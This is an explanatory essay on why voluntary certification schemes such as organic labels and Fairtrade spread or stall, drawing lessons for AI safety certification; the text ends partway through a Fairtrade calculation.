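# Why voluntary certification schemes spread or stall, and what this means for AI safety certification

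## What certification schemes are and why firms join them

A voluntary certification scheme has a written standard, a way of checking firms or products against it, and a certificate or mark for those that pass. The law does not require firms to take part, but customers may refuse to buy from firms without the certificate. Early examples include the Chicago Board of Trade, which began grading wheat in 1848, and the bureau that American fire insurers set up in 1894, which tested electrical fittings for a fee and became Underwriters Laboratories. Such marks now appear on organic vegetables, Fairtrade coffee and Energy Star fridges, and companies ask one another for information security certificates.

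Some of these schemes spread through whole markets, while others stayed small or shut down. The reasons matter to anyone who wants firms to prove something that the law does not require them to prove. For some years, this has included people who want AI companies to prove that their systems are safe.

### The parts of a scheme

Matus (2010), in *Standardization, Certification, and Labeling*, distinguishes three terms that people use almost interchangeably. A standard is a set of criteria for a product, process or service. Certification means verifying that something meets those criteria, and a label or mark shows the result to the buyer.

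Often one organization writes a standard and another checks whether firms meet it. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, publishes standards for quality management (ISO 9001) and environmental management (ISO 14001), but it does not certify firms or let anyone use its logo in connection with certification. An "ISO certificate" comes from a certifier, usually a private company, that has checked the firm against ISO's standard. It carries the certifier's own name and logo, and ISO admits that the public sometimes misunderstands this. An auditor does similar work but may only report the findings, without issuing a certificate. "Assurance" covers both kinds of work and means checking a claim and reporting the result to people who rely on it.

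Accreditation is a check on the certifiers themselves, in which an accreditation body, usually a national one, confirms that a certifier works to international rules. Accreditation is not compulsory, and ISO warns against assuming that an unaccredited certifier is a bad one. Since 1 January 2026 a single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, has managed the agreements by which countries recognise each other's accreditation. UKAS, the British accreditation body, gives the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere" in *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*.

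The firm that wants the certificate usually pays both the cost of meeting the standard (new equipment, staff time, a lot of paperwork) and the certifier's charge for the audit, often with a further fee for using the mark. The certifier's customer is therefore the firm it is judging. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a survey of the economics, treat this as the central weakness of outside checking. Their best-known case is bond ratings, where the company issuing the bond chooses and pays the rating agency, which gives the agency a reason to be generous.

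Competition does not reliably stop certifiers from favouring the sellers who pay them, because a firm can shop around for a lenient certifier. Reputation may not stop it either, since a garage that tests car exhausts can win business by being known for easy passes. This is why many American motor vehicle departments test the garages anonymously. Charging buyers instead removes the motive to please sellers, but the certifier then struggles to make money because people can often judge quality for free, for example from the length of the queue outside a business.

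### What the buyer cannot see

Certification exists because sellers know things that buyers don't. The economist George Akerlof gave the classic account of this problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), with used cars as the example. An owner knows whether a car is good or bad (a "lemon"), but a buyer can't tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep them. The average quality of the cars on sale falls, buyers offer less, and more owners decide not to sell.

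Suppose car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times that, so every car could be sold at a price that benefits both sides. But at a price p, only owners of cars with quality below p will sell. The average quality on offer is then p/2, which is worth only three quarters of p to a buyer who cannot tell the cars apart. Nobody will buy at any price, so the market disappears.

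The buyer of a used car eventually learns how good it is, but some qualities of a product stay hidden even after purchase. Matus gives the example of an apple. The shopper can see its colour and will learn its taste, but will never learn from eating it what the orchard did to the local river. In *Green Clubs*, an economic model of environmental labels, van 't Veld and Kotchen (2010) build on this point. If buyers cannot observe cleaner production and have no reason to believe a firm's own claims, no firm can charge extra for it, and no firm adopts it.

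AI has the same problem. In *AI Certification*, Schuett (2021) summarised a paper written with Peter Cihon and others, and argued that outsiders can hardly judge how biased a system is or whether its makers followed the principles they profess. That paper found seven active or proposed AI certification programmes as of 2020, which varied in kind and included a Finnish civics course.

### What a firm weighs

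A firm gains from joining when

price premium + access to customers + legal benefit > cost of complying + cost of being audited.

The price premium is the extra amount buyers pay for a certified product over an uncertified one. Access is the business a firm would lose, or never win, without the certificate. Access can matter a great deal even when certified goods earn no premium.

Legal benefit is anything a public authority offers firms in return for joining, such as fewer inspections or less paperwork. The US Environmental Protection Agency's Performance Track programme, for example, made its members a low priority for routine inspection. Nash found, however, that the government-run environmental programmes with the largest regulatory benefits tended to have the fewest members. This is because an agency that is about to relax its supervision has good reason to ask more of firms first, and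 meeting those requirements raises the cost of joining.

Some other motives fit the formula loosely. Matus lists the hope of heading off a new law and the chance to learn better working methods. Another is the fear of being blamed for a competitor's mistakes. After the chemical disaster at Bhopal in India, American chemical companies expected the public to blame the whole industry, and their trade association made a safety programme, Responsible Care, a condition of membership.

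Much of the benefit of joining a scheme depends on who else has joined. The political scientists Potoski and Prakash treat a scheme as a club whose members share a brand name. The value of that name offsets the cost of joining, but a name that nobody recognises is worth little. Van 't Veld and Kotchen similarly observe that when more firms carry a mark, buyers are more likely to know it and the fixed costs of running the scheme are shared by more firms.

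### A market of 100 firms

In a hypothetical market, 100 firms are numbered from lowest to highest certification cost. Firm i would pay 20 + 0.6i thousand dollars a year to comply and be audited, so the cost ranges from $20,600 for firm 1 to $80,000 for firm 100. When n firms are certified, certification is worth 10 + 0.8n thousand dollars a year to each of them.

If no firm is certified, firm 1 would have to pay 20.6 thousand for a mark that brings in 10.8 thousand when only one firm holds it. It stays out, and so do the other firms, whose costs are higher. If all 100 firms are certified, the mark brings each of them 90 thousand. Even firm 100 pays only 80 thousand, so no firm wants to leave. The same firms with the same costs can settle in either state, but all of them would be better off if everyone joined.

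The take-off point is the level of take-up above which the scheme grows without further help and below which it shrinks. It is the point at which the member with the highest costs breaks even. If the n firms with the lowest costs have joined, that member is firm n, and its yearly gain is (10 + 0.8n) − (20 + 0.6n), or 0.2n − 10. This is zero at n = 50, so the take-off point is 50 firms.

| Firms certified | Worth of the mark to each | Cost to the dearest firm inside | Its gain or loss | Its gain with 15 extra |
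|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8 | 20.6 | −9.8 | 5.2 |
| 30 | 34.0 | 38.0 | −4.0 | 11.0 |
| 50 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 | 15.0 |
| 51 | 50.8 | 50.6 | 0.2 | 15.2 |
| 60 | 58.0 | 56.0 | 2.0 | 17.0 |
| 100 | 90.0 | 80.0 | 10.0 | 25.0 |

*All money in thousands of dollars a year.*

The last column assumes that outside help makes certification worth an extra 15 thousand a year to every certified firm. A charity could provide this by refunding part of the bill, or a large customer could adopt a purchasing rule that sends that much more profit to certified suppliers. Firm 1 now gains 25.8 thousand from certification and pays 20.6 thousand for it, so it joins. However many firms are certified, the one with the highest cost still comes out ahead, so firms keep joining until all 100 are certified.

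The help need not be permanent, but when it ends matters a lot. If it ends at 30 firms, the mark alone is worth 34 thousand, and firms 24 to 30 leave because they pay more than that. With 23 members the mark is worth 28.4 thousand and only 14 firms still cover their costs. Membership then falls to 2, and then to none. If the help ends at 60 firms, the mark is worth 58 thousand and the member with the highest costs pays 56 thousand, so no member leaves and firm 61 would profit from joining.

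A funder can easily stop paying too early. Suppose firms decide once a year whether to join, each counting last year's members plus itself. With the extra 15 thousand, 9 firms join in the first year, and the total rises to 21, 37 and 59 over the next three. After three years, the funder would see a third of the market certified and quick growth, and might well stop paying. The scheme would then lose all its members, though one more year of payments would have been enough to sustain it.

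One small, public-spirited firm could not get the scheme started by joining at a loss. If firm 1 joined, firm 2 would still have to pay 21.2 thousand for a mark worth 11.6 thousand. But if the 51 firms with the lowest costs join on the same day, the mark is worth 50.8 thousand to each of them and none pays more than 50.6 thousand. The other 49 firms then follow. A bloc of 49 would lose members, because firm 49 would pay 49.4 thousand for a mark worth 49.2 thousand.

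In *Social Reinforcement*, the economists Geoffrey Heal and Howard Kunreuther (2007) define a tipping set as a group of players who, by changing their choice, make it best for everyone else to change too. In one of their games, each of ten players gets 4 points for staying, or one point for each other player who has moved if they move themselves. It takes five players moving together to get the rest to move.

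In another game, staying put is worth 0.91 points to player 1, 1.82 to player 2 and so on up to 9.1 for player 10. Player 10 can start the whole chain alone but ends up with 9 points instead of 9.1, so someone would have to make up the difference. A companion paper, *Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007), shows that the smallest group able to tip the outcome is also the cheapest to win over, so a sponsor who can identify that group doesn't need to pay the whole market.

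The underlying idea comes from a sociology paper, Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), which defined a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before that person will. Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square. One will riot unprompted, one will riot after seeing one rioter, one needs to see two, and so on up to 99, so all 100 riot. If the person who needs one rioter needed two instead, only the first person would riot. In the certification market, firm 1 will join only if membership, counting itself, reaches 14, and firm 100 needs 88, so no firm is willing to join first.

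Granovetter warned against inferring people's preferences from the collective outcome, and his warning also applies to certification. A scheme may stall even though many firms would gladly have joined it had it been larger.

The example leaves out a good deal. It assumes that every certified firm meets the standard, but Matus describes factories that hide underage workers on inspection day. It also assumes a single mark, but rival marks are common, as in forestry. If 60 firms split evenly between two marks that buyers had to learn separately, each mark would have 30 firms and both would shrink.

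The value of a genuine certification mark does not keep rising as more firms join. Van 't Veld and Kotchen point out that buyers may pay less for a green product once it is widely available, a problem often raised about Fairtrade coffee, and that administrative costs per firm may rise as a scheme grows. In their model, existing members can then want to close the scheme to new firms while outsiders still want to join. Government schemes generally have to admit any firm that qualifies.

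### When the wrong firms join

Fraud changes which firms join a certification scheme first. The mechanism is adverse selection, which Akerlof explained with health insurance. When an insurer raises its price, healthy people drop out and people who expect to be ill stay, so the average customer gets sicker and the price has to rise again. Similarly, a weakly checked certification mark tends to attract the firms that most need to look trustworthy.

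If the certifier barely checks, a firm that has changed nothing pays only the fee, while an honest firm also pays to meet the standard. The firm that has changed nothing therefore has more reason to join. It may also have the most to gain, because a firm with a good reputation already has its customers' trust. Dranove and Jin suggest this as one reason why uncertified firms are sometimes no worse than certified ones. Uncertified firms are sometimes even better. A 2006 paper by Benjamin Edelman, which Dranove and Jin cite, found that websites with the TRUSTe privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it.

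So a scheme can pass its take-off point and still fail to achieve its purpose. Take-up, the share of eligible firms, products or sales that are certified, measures only whether a scheme has spread.

### Who can start a scheme

Different actors can change each term in the firm's sum. A funder can lower firms' costs by paying for some or all of the scheme. A regulator can give the certificate legal force, for instance by easing inspections for firms that hold it. A buyer can make the certificate a condition of purchase. One government can do all three. A first mover, meaning a large firm that joins early, affects the number n, because one household name carrying a mark may teach buyers to recognise it as effectively as dozens of small firms would.

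A sponsor is an actor outside the certified firms whose money, law or purchasing makes it worthwhile for them to join. The first mover is the exception, since it acts from inside the market. (van 't Veld and Kotchen use "sponsor" for whoever runs a scheme, which is a different thing: an environmental group can run one without the money or buying power to make any firm join.)

Whether voluntary schemes stall without a powerful sponsor, as is commonly claimed, depends on how much a certificate is worth when hardly anyone has heard of it, and that differs from market to market. In the 100-firm market, the scheme stalls without a sponsor if an unknown certificate is worth 10 thousand. If it is worth 20 thousand, firm 1 joins unaided and the other 99 follow.

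There is also a respectable opposing theory, which economists call unravelling, in which firms prove their quality without a sponsor. Dranove and Jin set it out. Suppose that firms can prove their quality at no cost. The best firm does so to stand out. Buyers then think less of the firms that stay silent, so the best of those proves its quality too, and this continues until only the worst firm is silent.

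That argument needs strong assumptions, though. Proof has to be free, and buyers have to notice a missing mark and take it as bad news, which they often don't. Only about half of American health maintenance organisations, a type of health insurer, chose to publish their quality scores through the industry's main accrediting body. Many makers of high-fat salad dressing left the fat content off the label until the law required it. The fattiest dressings then lost sales, so shoppers evidently had not assumed that unlabelled dressings were high in fat. Buyers can infer almost nothing from the absence of a new and rare mark, so a scheme most needs to give firms some other reason to join at that stage.

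A single scheme that passed its take-off point with no funder, regulator or large buyer behind it would refute the strict version of the claim. Schemes that stalled despite having a sponsor would instead show that sponsorship is not enough.

When a successful scheme has a sponsor, it is harder to tell whether the sponsor caused the success, because governments and big retailers like to adopt marks that are already popular. A sponsor that arrived after the growth did not cause it. The order of events therefore matters as much as the sponsor's size, and so does what happened to take-up after the money or the purchasing rule ended.

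## Organic food

Organic farmers avoid synthetic pesticides and fertilisers and keep their soil fertile with manure, crop rotation and cover crops. Shoppers can't check any of this by looking at the food or eating it, so the organic trade depends heavily on certification. Private bodies ran that certification for years before American and European governments wrote legal definitions of organic food. Only the European governments also paid large numbers of farmers to meet the definition.

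*Market-Led Versus Government-Facilitated Growth* (Dimitri and Oberholtzer 2005), a study for the US Department of Agriculture, traces organic farming to England and Germany in the 1920s. It reached the United States in 1938. Growers' associations such as California Certified Organic Farmers, founded in 1973, later wrote their own rules and inspected farms against them. In Europe, the Soil Association in Britain, KRAV in Sweden and Skal in the Netherlands each had a mark that many shoppers knew. Their international federation, IFOAM, wrote a set of basic standards in the 1980s but never got a single standard adopted worldwide.

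### How governments took over the definition

By the late 1990s, 17 American states required certification for food sold as organic, 13 had some kind of rule but no outside inspection, and 20 had no rules. Each certifier used its own standard. Two economists compared these standards and found only minor differences, except on livestock. But shoppers had no way of knowing that the standards were mostly similar, and the industry worried that people no longer knew what "organic" meant.

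The industry therefore lobbied for a national rule, and Congress passed the Organic Foods Production Act in 1990. The Act required USDA to set a single national standard, so that buyers could rely on it and goods could cross state lines. USDA took until December 1997 to publish a draft. The draft did not rule out genetically modified ingredients, irradiation or sewage sludge as fertiliser, and it drew more than 275,000 public comments, most of them hostile. USDA banned all three in the final rule, which was published in 2000 and took full effect on 21 October 2002, twelve years after the Act.

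Denmark passed a law on organic farming in 1987 and had a state mark, a red Ø, by about 1990. Government inspectors, not private certifiers, checked compliance. The European Community followed with Regulation 2092/91, which set minimum rules for organic crops in every member country and took effect in 1993. Rules for livestock came only in 2000. Each country decided how to enforce the regulation and who would inspect. In the early 2000s Germany had 22 private certifiers, the Netherlands gave one private body a monopoly, and Finland, like Denmark, used public officials.

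### What a legal definition does for a label

A legal definition gives the word "organic" one meaning, so certified farms are no longer split between rival marks that shoppers must learn separately. This helps even if many certifiers remain, because every certified farm now makes that word more valuable.

US law also requires all but the smallest farms to have a certificate before they can sell their crops as organic. The scheme is still voluntary, since farmers may grow the same crops in the same way and sell them without the word. But a competitor who claims to be organic without the required certificate now breaks the law, so more of the price premium goes to the farms that paid for an inspection. This makes the certificate worth more even to the earliest members, who struggled in the 100-firm market because an unknown mark earned them too little.

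Someone has to enforce the restriction on using the word "organic". The American rule set penalties for misusing the organic seal, while the European regulation left penalties to each country.

USDA accredits private certifiers instead of replacing them, and the number of accredited certifiers grew from 42 in April 2002 to 97 in March 2005, with 64 more applying. Accreditation worked less smoothly in Europe. A certificate from any approved body was legally valid in every member country, but some certifiers with well-known brands insisted on stricter standards than the law required. A farmer could therefore hold a legal certificate and still find that customers wanted a different one.

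Official backing alone did not make a new mark popular. The EU introduced a voluntary organic logo in 2000, but five years later few companies were using it because shoppers in several countries already knew a national or private mark. The EU made the logo compulsory on packaged organic food from member states in 2010.

The law protects only the word "organic". "Regenerative" farming, which aims to improve the soil, has no USDA definition. *Organic Situation Report, 2025 Edition* (Raszap Skorbiansky, 2025) explains that some regenerative labels require USDA organic certification, but others don't. *What's holding organic back* (Crawford, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the American organic industry counted such rival claims among the obstacles to its growth, along with doubts about the integrity of organic certification itself.

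### What subsidies do

A subsidy makes a certificate cheaper to earn, whereas a legal definition makes it worth more. Under Regulation 2078/92, part of a 1992 reform of European farm policy, member countries could pay farmers to convert to organic methods and to continue with them, and the EU shared the cost. Most countries started paying in 1994. Farmers usually signed five-year contracts and had to refund the money if they went back to conventional crops early.

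European governments had two reasons for paying farmers to convert. Organic grain yields in Europe are about 60–70% of conventional ones, so converting reduces a farmer's income. Organic farming also makes water cleaner and soil healthier, which benefits people who never buy the food, and shoppers don't pay for those benefits. American officials mostly saw organic food as a consumer preference that called for honest labelling but not public money.

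The sums were very different. European governments spent almost €500 million on organic land in 2001, and organic farms received about €185 a hectare from these environmental programmes, against €89 for conventional farms. The US government set aside about $7 million exclusively for organic programmes in 2005, most of it for research. (In 2002 Congress also agreed to refund part of farmers' certification costs.)

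Subsidies and certificates can exist without each other. In 2003 Sweden was paying for about 180,000 hectares of uncertified land that was farmed organically, on the view that the countryside benefits whether or not the food carries a label. In *Organic farming in the EU* (2024), the European Court of Auditors concluded that the roughly €12 billion paid to farmers for organic practices between 2014 and 2022 had helped to increase the organic area. But it also found that governments had done too little to develop the market for what the land produced, and did not always make sure that the subsidised land produced organic food.

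### Europe's land and America's shoppers

Dimitri and Oberholtzer compared Europe and the United States. Europe had far more organic land and about twenty times as many organic farms, but similar sales. Supply in Europe had at times exceeded demand, and some regions produced so much organic milk that prices fell and farmers left the sector. In the United States, shoppers wanted more than farmers could supply. They concluded that the choice of policy made little difference to meeting consumer demand, but mattered to governments that wanted organic farming for its own sake.

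Their comparison has held up well. Willer, Schlatter and Trávníček (2026), in *The World of Organic Agriculture*, give the figures for 2024.

| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Organic farmland, 2001 | 4.4m hectares, about 3.5% | 0.95m hectares, 0.25% |
| Organic farmland, 2024 | 18.1m hectares, 11.1% | 3.2m hectares, 0.8% |
| Retail sales, 2003 | €10.0bn | €8.0bn |
| Retail sales, 2024 | €49.5bn | €60.4bn |

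*The EU had 15 members in the earlier years and 27 in 2024. The American land figure for 2024 comes from a wider count than the one for 2001. Dimitri and Oberholtzer put the European share for 2001 at 2% in their introduction, but the areas they list imply about 3.5%.*

The organic share of farmland was about 14 times as large in Europe as in the United States in 2001, and it still is. The gap is wider by USDA's narrower count, which put organic land at 0.6% of American farmland in 2021. But the EU sold about a quarter more organic food than the United States in 2003 and now sells almost a fifth less, although it has over 100 million more people. Americans spend roughly €180 per person on organic food each year, and EU residents spend €110.

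So subsidies match the gap in land but not the gap in sales. American demand for organic food has not led to more organic farmland in the US either. According to NCAT's *Organic Market Report Shows Strong Growth* (2026), organic products made up 6.1% of the US food market in 2025. *U.S. Organic Farm Sales Reach $14.3B Even as Acreage Shrinks 2%* (Good, 2026) reports from a USDA survey that sales by organic farms rose 28% before adjusting for inflation over the four years to 2025, while organic land shrank by 2%. Imports meet much of the remaining demand. American farms grow only about a third of the organic soybeans the country uses, including soybean meal.

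In 2022, USDA announced a $300 million programme to help farmers convert to organic farming. Much of the money went to advice, and the programme's conservation contracts covered only 15,700 acres in 2023. That is far too little land to test whether European-style payments would work in America.

It is harder to tell whether the subsidies caused the gap, because the two regions also differ in farm size, land prices and food scares. Mad cow disease, for example, led many Europeans to buy organic meat and milk but barely affected American shoppers. Within Europe, differences in payments only loosely explain how much farmland is organic. In the early 2000s Belgium paid €269 a hectare under one of the EU programmes and Austria paid €286, yet organic farms covered 1.7% of farmland in Belgium and 9.7% in Austria. Britain paid only €45 and reached 4.4%.

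In 2024 organic farmers managed 15.6% of the EU's permanent grassland but only 7.7% of its arable land. A likely explanation is that a flat payment per hectare covers the cost of conversion on rough pasture but not on intensively farmed cropland. A European country without subsidies would be a better test of their effect, but even the Netherlands, which Dimitri and Oberholtzer describe as close to the American approach, subsidised about 63% of its organic land.

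Government targets for organic farmland have had little visible effect without enough money or demand. Denmark aimed for 12% of its farmland by 2003 and reached 6.1%. The EU now has a non-binding target of 25% by 2030, and the European Court of Auditors calculated that the yearly increase would have to double to reach it.

Subsidies for organic farming do not create demand for organic food. Organic farms covered 5.1% of Romanian farmland in 2022, nearly half the Danish share, but Romanians spent €2 per person on organic food, compared with €365 in Denmark. Danes are much richer, but Denmark also had a single familiar state label and sold over 85% of its organic food through ordinary food shops as early as the 2000s.

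Most European governments also kept paying farmers after they had converted. In 2001 the OECD suggested that aid for organic farmers should last only through conversion and the period just after it. In the early 2000s Britain and most of France paid only farmers who were converting. Organic land kept growing in France up to 2003, while in Britain it fell by 6% that year after five years of growth. Those totals include land still in conversion, so they don't show how many farmers stayed organic once their own payments ended. EU members plan to spend about €14.7 billion on organic farming between 2023 and 2027, and it is still unclear whether the sector as a whole would keep its farmers without the money.

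### The grain fraud

The higher price that makes certification pay for honest farmers also rewards fraud. Organic corn for animal feed looks the same as ordinary corn, but between 2011 and 2021 it sold for more than double the price, an average difference of $5.66 a bushel.

Randy Constant, a Missouri farmer and grain dealer, sold about $142 million of grain between 2010 and 2017, and prosecutors found that more than 90% of what he sold as organic was not organic. Much of it was fed to animals whose meat was then sold as organic. Some of his fields were certified, so he had genuine paperwork to show his customers. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud, and in 2019 a federal judge sentenced him to just over ten years in prison.

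The organic grain fraud ran for about seven years, even though the government had already defined "organic", accredited the certifiers and set penalties. An inspector who visits a certified field once a year can confirm that the field is organic without learning that its owner sells far more grain than it could grow. The law did allow prosecutors to treat the sales as a serious crime, which would have been harder when each certifier used its own definition of organic.

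USDA responded to frauds of this kind with the Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule, which firms had to follow from March 2024. It requires certification for many traders and brokers who previously didn't need it, and an electronic certificate for each organic import. Inspectors must also compare the amount of organic product that a firm sells with the amount it grew or bought, a check that Constant would have struggled to pass. In a chapter on the United States in Willer and colleagues, an official of the industry's trade association reports that the rule was fully in operation in 2025 and has significantly strengthened the market's integrity. The chapter doesn't estimate how much fraud there was before or after the rule, so this judgment is based on the new controls rather than on measured results.

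### Did the state dilute the standard?

Many early organic farmers distrusted official involvement, with some reason. The 1997 draft would have left room for practices they considered the opposite of organic. The final rule let manufacturers use some synthetic substances in processed organic food and let dairy herds eat 20% non-organic feed during most of their conversion year. Arthur Harvey, an organic blueberry grower from Maine, sued, and in 2005 a federal court ruled that both allowances conflicted with the 1990 Act. Congress then amended the Act to allow the synthetic ingredients.

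The organic movement's own standards, written by IFOAM, are stricter in some respects than American or European law. A legal definition of "organic" makes it harder for stricter farmers to profit from their extra effort, because farmers who do only the legal minimum can use the same word. This is a mild version of the problem Akerlof described in the used-car market, where buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones.

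Defenders of the state's role can point out that public objections to the 1997 draft succeeded. Parts of the standard have also become stricter since then. Most organic livestock farms have had to meet tougher welfare rules since January 2025, and all must comply fully by 2029. A legal minimum also leaves room for stricter private marks. KRAV and the Soil Association kept theirs after the European regulation came in, and some American regenerative labels now add requirements to the USDA rules.

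The objection is right about the strictest certifiers, whose standards did not become law. It is weaker as a claim about the whole market, because a fair comparison includes the 20 American states that had no organic rules, where sellers could call food organic without any inspection.

### What the private schemes had achieved

American organic sales grew by about 20% a year throughout the 1990s, before any federal standard was in force, so the federal rule did not start the market's growth. Certified farmland rose by about 70% between 1997 and 2001. From 2000 to the early 2020s, with the rule in place for most of that time, sales grew by roughly 9% a year after inflation. This slower growth isn't evidence that the rule held the market back, because growth usually slows as a market gets bigger.

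The spread of organic certification before the national rule is strong but not conclusive evidence that a voluntary scheme can succeed without a powerful sponsor. Seventeen states had made certification compulsory for anyone using the word "organic". Everyone in the trade had also known since 1990 that a national rule was coming, and farmers may have joined partly because they expected it.

The private schemes had also grown from almost nothing. In 2001, the year before the federal rule took full effect, organic products made up 1.4% of American food sales and certified farms covered a quarter of one percent of the country's farmland. In 1998 natural food shops still sold 63% of the country's organic food, about twice as much as ordinary supermarkets.

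## Fairtrade

Fairtrade is a certification scheme for crops such as coffee, cocoa, bananas and tea, which farmers in poorer countries grow and shoppers in richer ones buy. Unlike "organic", the word has no legal definition, and no government pays farmers by the hectare to join. Charities started the scheme, and supermarkets and well-known brands brought it into ordinary shops.

Fairtrade has farming rules, but its main purpose, unusually, is to leave poor farmers with more money than they would otherwise earn, whereas an organic certificate repays farmers for a more expensive way of farming. This makes Fairtrade attractive to a very large number of farmers.

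### How the money moves

Coffee is the clearest example of how Fairtrade works. A small farmer usually can't join alone, so family farms form a cooperative that elects its leaders and votes on its spending. The cooperative pays for a yearly audit, which a company called FLOCERT oversees. The standard bans forced labour, child labour and discrimination, and limits dangerous pesticides.

An importer who wants to sell the coffee as Fairtrade must sign a contract of at least a year and offer part of the money before the harvest. The price per pound is

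the market price or the minimum price, whichever is higher, + the premium.

The minimum price for washed arabica, a common type of good-quality coffee, has been $2.00 a pound since 1 December 2026, according to Brown (2026), in *Fairtrade International Raises Price Minimums Again*. Assuming a premium of 20 cents, the rate set in 2011, an importer pays $2.20 when coffee trades at $1.50 in New York. When it trades at $3.00, the minimum has no effect and the importer pays $3.20.

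The premium goes to the cooperative, and the members vote on how to use it. One Guatemalan cooperative recently used it to buy organic fertiliser and lime. Premiums can stay fixed for decades. Fairtrade America's *25 Percent Premium Increase Sweetens the Deal for Cane Sugar Farmers* announced in November 2026 that the premium on ordinary cane sugar would rise from $60 to $75 a tonne, the first increase since the 1990s.

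A brand that prints the Fairtrade mark on its packaging pays a licence fee to the Fairtrade organisation in its country. In Switzerland these fees came to 9.3 million francs in 2025, a little under 1% of what shoppers spent on Fairtrade goods. Fairtrade International, based in Bonn, writes the standards, and farmers' and workers' representatives hold half the votes in its general assembly.

### From church shops to supermarkets

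By 1988, Dutch charities had long been selling coffee from poor farmers' cooperatives through churches and volunteer-run shops, but few people shopped there. That year Solidaridad, a church-backed development organisation, launched the Max Havelaar label with Frans van der Hoff, a Dutch priest who worked with coffee growers in southern Mexico. Any roaster who accepted the terms could use the label, so ordinary supermarkets could now sell the coffee. Labelled coffee won two or three per cent of the Dutch coffee market within a few years.

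Groups in other countries copied the idea, including one in Switzerland in 1992. The national bodies formed an international federation in 1997 and introduced a common mark in 2002.

Campaigners helped bring large brands into Fairtrade. In 2000 Global Exchange, a human rights group in San Francisco, planned protests outside Starbucks shops in about 30 American cities. Days before they were due, Starbucks agreed to sell Fairtrade coffee. The deal put the mark in front of millions of customers, but Starbucks also wrote its own buying standard, which came to cover most of its coffee.

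Public bodies supported Fairtrade mostly by endorsing it. Garstang, a small town in Lancashire, declared itself the first Fairtrade Town in 2000. To earn the title, a town's council must, among other things, resolve to support Fairtrade and serve Fairtrade products at meetings. Fairtrade Deutschland's *Fairness* (2026) reports that Germany now has 933 such towns and that half its population lives in one. Councils buy little coffee, so their resolutions probably help Fairtrade more through publicity than through purchases.

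Governments also fund some projects with farmers. But Fairtrade International's *Fairness First* puts the total raised for projects between 2021 and 2025 at €59 million, far less than the billions the EU spent on organic farms.

The supermarkets did far more for sales. In Britain, the Co-op moved all its own-brand chocolate to Fairtrade in 2002, and Sainsbury's did the same with its bananas in 2007. When a shop sells only Fairtrade bananas, its customers buy them without having to choose them over others. Cadbury's Dairy Milk became Fairtrade in 2009 and KitKat in 2010.

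### How much of the market it has

Switzerland is Fairtrade's strongest market. Fairtrade Max Havelaar's *Annual Report 2025* puts spending at 119 francs per person and estimates that the mark covers 86% of the cane sugar sold in shops. Germans spent about €37 each in the same year, according to yumda's *Sales of Fairtrade products rise to 2.9 billion euros*. In Belgium, the label is on a fifth of the bananas sold, according to The Brussels Times' *One in five bananas sold in Belgium now carries Fairtrade label*. Fairtrade is much weaker in the Czech Republic, where it had 3.3% of the coffee market in 2025, according to Agris.cz's *Prodeje fairtradové kávy v ČR loni klesly o čtvrtinu* (2026).

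| Fairtrade's share of sales | Switzerland, 2025 | Belgium, 2025 | Germany, 2024 | Czech Republic, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bananas | 49% | 20.2% | 16% | no figure |
| Chocolate or cocoa | just under 20% | 22.7% | just under 21% | no figure |
| Coffee | just under 20% | 4.1% | 5.3% | 3.3% |

*The national bodies count in slightly different ways. The Belgian chocolate figure covers bars only, and the German one covers cocoa.*

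Fairtrade's share of coffee is much smaller worldwide. In 2024, 36 years after the first packet went on sale, Fairtrade sold 142,000 tonnes, about 2% of the world's coffee, and its cooperatives included about 5% of the world's small coffee farmers.

Recognition and trust don't explain the differences between countries. In surveys, 92% of Swiss respondents and 89% of Germans know the Fairtrade mark, and 81% in each country trust it, yet its share of the coffee market is nearly four times as high in Switzerland. Swiss shoppers are richer, which must help. But income and the mark's reputation can't explain why its market share differs between bananas and coffee within one country, since the same people buy both.

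A likelier explanation is that supermarkets have more control over the bananas they sell than over the coffee. Their bananas face little competition from famous brands, so a supermarket can switch all of them to Fairtrade with one decision. Much of the coffee is sold under roasters' own brands, and each roaster has to be persuaded separately. About 80% of Swiss Fairtrade sales go through retailers, and one of them, Coop, stocks over 1,500 Fairtrade products.

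### What the label does to sales

Ethical shoppers look very common in surveys. In one from 2006, over 75% of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents a pound more for Fairtrade coffee. But people like to make themselves look good, so *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* (Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira, 2015) tested what shoppers did.

Researchers worked with 26 New England stores of a large American grocery chain and chose the two best-selling coffees sold from bulk bins. Both already met the Fairtrade standard, but the stores had barely advertised it. Each store put a Fair Trade label on the bins for four weeks, and for another four weeks used a label of the same size and colour that showed only the supplier's brand. They included the brand label because any new label might attract attention. The researchers paired similar stores and randomly chose which store in each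 pair started with which label.

Two coffees sold about 10% more with the Fair Trade label than without it, at the same price. Sales of some unlabelled coffees fell, so part of the increase came from customers switching.

In a separate test, the researchers raised the price of both coffees by $1 a pound and put up a sign linking the increase to Fair Trade. Sales of the more expensive coffee, normally $11.99, held steady, though this estimate is rough and would also fit a modest fall. Past promotions in the same stores had suggested that an increase of this size would cut sales by about a third. Sales of the cheaper coffee, normally $10.99, fell by more than 30%, about as much as they would have without any label. Many of those customers seem to have switched to the one bulk coffee that still cost $10.99.

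So a label can raise sales when it adds nothing to the price, and some shoppers will pay extra for it, but people who buy the cheapest product mostly won't. The experiment ran for a few weeks in one chain in a fairly prosperous region, and shoppers elsewhere may care less. For a company selling a cheap mass-market product, the price premium in the 100-firm market calculation may be close to zero. The company then has to pay the farmers' minimum price and the Fairtrade premium out of its own margin.

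### Why farmers gain less than the premium

In the 100-firm market, each new member made the mark more valuable to the rest. The same may be true for the brands that print the Fairtrade mark, but each new farming cooperative makes certification less valuable to the others. Shoppers buy a limited amount of Fairtrade coffee, so a newly certified cooperative takes sales from those already certified.

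Suppose shoppers buy 10 million pounds of Fairtrade coffee a year, and farmers earn 10 cents extra on each pound sold with the mark. Each cooperative grows 1 million pounds and pays 2 cents for certification on every pound it grows, whether or not it sells that pound as Fairtrade.

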